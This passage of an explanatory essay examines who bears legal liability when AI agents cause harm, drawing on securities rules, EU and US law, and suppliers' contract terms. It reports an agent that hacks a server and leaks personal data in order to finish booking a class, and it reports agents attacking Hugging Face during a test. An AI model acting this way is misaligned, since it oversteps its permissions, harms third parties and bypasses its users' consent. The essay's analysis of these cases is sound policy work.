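Stock markets had to deal with fast, unsupervised software long before AI agents. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

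The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large trading firm. In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared new code for its order system, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, on 1 August, an instruction meant for the new code set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

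One could describe this as a technician's error. The SEC's order of October 2013 concentrated on what the firm had failed to build:

- Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with the orders that had come in.
- The account where the unexplained trades collected had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.
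- Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC fined the firm $12 million but did not penalise the chief executive. It did fault his certificate for 2012, which did not certify that the firm's controls complied with the rule.

Under the rule, a regulator can ask the broker why nothing stopped an order and ask the chief executive what he checked before signing, without first working out why the software sent it. But the signature did not prevent Knight's $460 million loss, and the SEC acted only afterward. The fine was less than 3% of that loss. If the risk of losing so much did not lead the firm to build proper controls, the threat of paying for harm may not lead companies that run agents to build them either.

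A similar rule would suit the shop's refund agent fairly well. The payment system could reject any refund without a recorded return, and stop issuing refunds after an unusual number in an hour. The rule would be less useful against the changed purchase date, because a false date can look like an ordinary correction, whereas a mistaken trade often has an odd price or size.

US guidance on agents includes some comparable controls, but they are voluntary. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes ten practices that three federal bodies published on 16 October for training and testing advanced agents. They include limiting agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. Developers do not have to certify that they follow the practices, and they face no fine for ignoring them.

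### Rules in Europe, California and Singapore

Newer rules apply more directly to AI. The main ones here are the EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive, California's AB 316, and Singapore's framework for agentic AI.

| Rule | Who answers | For what | What the duty attaches to | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer of a high-risk system | Building it so that people can oversee it | Design of the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
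| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Appointing capable overseers, monitoring and keeping logs | How the deployer organises its use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, and sometimes others who supply the product | Harm from a defective product | Design, once it has caused harm | 9 December 2026 |
| AB 316 | Anyone sued over AI they developed, modified or used | Creates no new duty, but removes one defence | The harmful action | Since January 2026 |
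| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits, checkpoints and other safeguards | Design | Since January 2026, voluntary |

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on software. An approval button alone would not meet these requirements, but experiments on approval suggest that even a well-informed overseer will miss many bad actions.

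Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The shop's manager needs roughly the same things to answer for her agent. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer could breach these duties without harming anyone, for example by naming an overseer who has no power to switch the system off.

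Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, so they almost certainly don't apply to the refund agent. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

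The Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software, including AI, counts as a product. Two provisions help claimants when it is hard to find out what went wrong inside an AI system. If a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

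The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. A customer could bring a claim under it if an agent destroyed her family photographs, but not if the agent wrongly refused her an $80 refund. PocketOS, which lost business data, would also have to rely on other law.

AB 316 is much narrower. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, but AB 316 applies to everyone from the developer to the user. It does not specify which company should pay, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

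Singapore's framework recommends that organisations restrict what an agent can do before they deploy it, but it does not make anyone legally liable. The government has also begun to examine what its courts would do if an agent caused serious harm.

### The agent that wanted to book a class

*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times article by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, describes a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group of lawyers and technologists. In its example, a user tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The agent needs her data, but the server that holds it is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the server, gets the data and books the class, but also leaks other people's personal information.

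The agent's written reasoning showed that it considered this a serious step and would normally have asked the user. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. Someone whose information leaked could sue for negligence, and a court would then have to consider duty, breach, foreseeability and causation.

A duty of care depends partly on whether two parties are close enough that one should be expected to consider the other. The company that offers the assistant sends it into other people's systems, so a court could fairly easily decide that the company owes some care to those the assistant might harm. The model's developer has a less direct connection and may never have heard of the assistant or the server. Courts have recognised duties between strangers before, but rarely across so many companies.

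Breach means failing to take reasonable care. The user asked for a class and had no reason to expect a break-in, so she probably did nothing wrong. The assistant's company could have made the agent wait whenever it needed consent and could not get it. The user might have missed a place in a class as a result, but that matters less than protecting strangers' data. A court might also ask whether the developer had tested how its model behaves when something blocks a task.

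Harm is foreseeable if the defendant could have expected its general kind, even if not the way it happened. In May 2026, The Business Times reasonably doubted that this would cover an agent that went from booking a class to carrying out a cyberattack. That doubt has weakened since July, when the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while trying to complete a test. A company that releases a similar agent now would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

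Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The leak would not have happened without the user's request, the missing rule about consent, the model's tendency to work around obstacles, and the weakness in the server. To choose between these causes, a claimant might need training data, logs and private code that she cannot get. In a civil case, she usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of three companies was at fault, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. None of these is above 50%, so she could lose against each company even though one of them was at fault. The EU directive's rules on evidence and presumptions could help her if the directive covers her loss.

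An earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, offers limited help. A glitch led trading software to make cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what the programmer had intended. That made sense because the software did exactly what its programmer had told it to. Nobody intended the class-booking agent to hack a server, so the programmer's intention would not identify who should pay.

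### Paying without fault

One way round these difficulties is strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. At a hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The Business Times objects that a company which tested its agent thoroughly would face the same exposure as one that did not, so it would lose its reason to test. This overlooks the fact that a safer agent causes fewer accidents. A company's expected cost is

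cost of testing + chance of harm × amount it must pay

Suppose a leak would cause $100,000 of harm. Without testing, the chance of a leak is 1%, so the expected cost is $1,000. Testing costs $300 and reduces the chance to 0.1%, which brings the total expected cost to $400. The company saves $600 on average by testing, even though it would have to pay for any leak in full.

The objection is stronger when a company cannot pay. A company with only $20,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $200 without testing and $320 with it. It therefore has a financial reason to skip the tests. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to test if insurers charged less for well-tested agents.

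Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, would adjust the rules according to how dangerous an agent is and whether anyone controls it. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they compare AI systems to animals under medieval English law. An ordinary chatbot is like a small dog whose owner pays for the occasional bite, while a system that sets priorities in an emergency room is more like a dangerous dog that needs closer regulation. Agents that are both dangerous and ownerless are like wolves, and the researchers want to keep them away from anything they could damage. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. With such tags, Hugging Face could have known whom to contact, provided the agents could not remove them.

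### A bill on hacking by agents

US hacking law has a gap. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, as Dickinson Wright explains. But a company that did not know its agent was breaking into a server did not intend the break-in, and the agent has no intention in the sense the law normally requires.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions:

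- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

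The operator's duty applies mainly to an action and the developer's to design. A lot would depend on the exact wording, because this summary describes the agent as acting "recklessly", and recklessness usually means that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's own description, in which users would be liable if they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is easier for a court to apply, because the court can ask what the operator knew and which limits she set.

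Large developers would find it hard to deny knowing that an agent could hack, since they test for this and often publish the results. Most disputes would therefore be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. The shop's two mistakes probably wouldn't count, because the agent had permission to pay refunds and edit orders.

The bill has not become law, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, says the senators "announced" the legislation, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced it, the first formal step toward passing a bill. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. If the bill has not passed by then, it will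 lapse and the senators would have to start again.

Its chances after that are hard to judge. Democrats will control both houses, but Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes any AI law uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation, and most of Hawley's Republican colleagues emphasised competition with China at the September hearing. The White House prefers a voluntary accord that Trump calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

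Courts may clarify the existing law sooner. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A nonprofit has sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### What suppliers' terms pass to the customer

Private contracts already divide much of the risk. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users are "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions." They also promise that directing Claude to take actions will not break any law that applies to the user. Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI providers, under which a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

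Such terms are common. Loyal Agents, a project that compares the consumer terms of AI companies, finds that xAI's terms put the risk on the user, provide the service "as is" and cap the company's liability.

These clauses attach to actions. The supplier does not have to show that the customer gave a bad instruction or chose a careless permission, because the customer agreed in advance to answer for whatever happens under her account. If the shop's agent wrongly refused a refund, the loss could pass along the chain as follows:

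1. The customer claims against the shop, because she bought the kettle there and has no contract with the AI supplier.
2. A tribunal follows *Moffatt* and holds the shop responsible for its own software.
3. The shop asks the supplier to contribute, and the supplier points to the terms.
4. The shop pays, even if the mistake came from a tendency in the model that it could neither see nor correct.

A liability cap can leave a shop with most of the loss even when the agent's supplier accepts some blame. Suppose the shop pays $120 a month for the agent and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees. If the agent makes 400 wrong payments of $80, the shop loses $32,000 and can recover at most $1,440 from the supplier, or 4.5% of the loss.

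The shop is unlikely to find the fault in advance. It can test the agent on sample complaints, but it cannot examine the model's training or change how the model weighs a vague instruction. Anthropic's school terms also forbid customers to reverse engineer the service. Under the SEC's market access rule, by contrast, a broker must answer for controls that it must also manage directly.

Suppliers have some good reasons for these terms. They do not see the customer's systems, so they cannot know that an engineer forgot to connect the record of returned parcels. The same model might write birthday greetings for one customer and pay invoices for another, so a supplier that covered every loss would have to charge the first customer for the second one's risks. Customers also choose the permissions and spending limits, and they might choose less carefully if someone else paid for mistakes. The ban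 on reverse engineering also has a commercial purpose, since it appears beside a ban on using the service to build a competing product.

These reasons justify making the shop pay for a missing connection or an excessive limit. They are much weaker when the fault lies in the model. Only the developer can retrain it, and the developer is more likely to recognise a pattern because it sees mistakes across thousands of customers, while a shop sees only its own. If the contract passes all those losses to the shop, the developer has less financial reason to fix the model, although it may still worry about losing customers.

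Some contract terms also suit AI that assists with work better than AI that executes it. In its school terms, Anthropic tells customers not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them independently. A teacher can check a draft lesson before using it, but when an agent pays a refund in seconds, nobody can check its reading of the policy first unless the deployer has added a review step before payment.

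The EU's AI Act can leave a deployer in a similar position. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants may take on the developer's legal duties, because it has turned the product into a high-risk system. The original developer normally has to help by providing information. But if the developer clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, it does not have to hand over the documentation, and the deployer can be left responsible for a design it knows little about.

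A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a stranger whose data an agent leaks can sue the supplier regardless of what the customer signed. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. An earlier US bill from Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to a release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill's contents list on congress.wiki includes a part on "unconscionable liability limitations". US courts have also let some claims against AI suppliers go forward. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Dickinson Wright describes, a job applicant could argue that a supplier of hiring software was itself liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

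A supplier can also choose to accept more duties. Loyal Agents points out that a company that builds an agent on another developer's model can promise its customers limited duties that the developer does not accept. The shop could look for a seller that will pay for errors the seller's own tests should have caught, give notice before the model changes, and hand over the full trace after a disputed refund. A small shop may have to accept standard terms, but a bank or a hospital group can refuse to buy without such promises.
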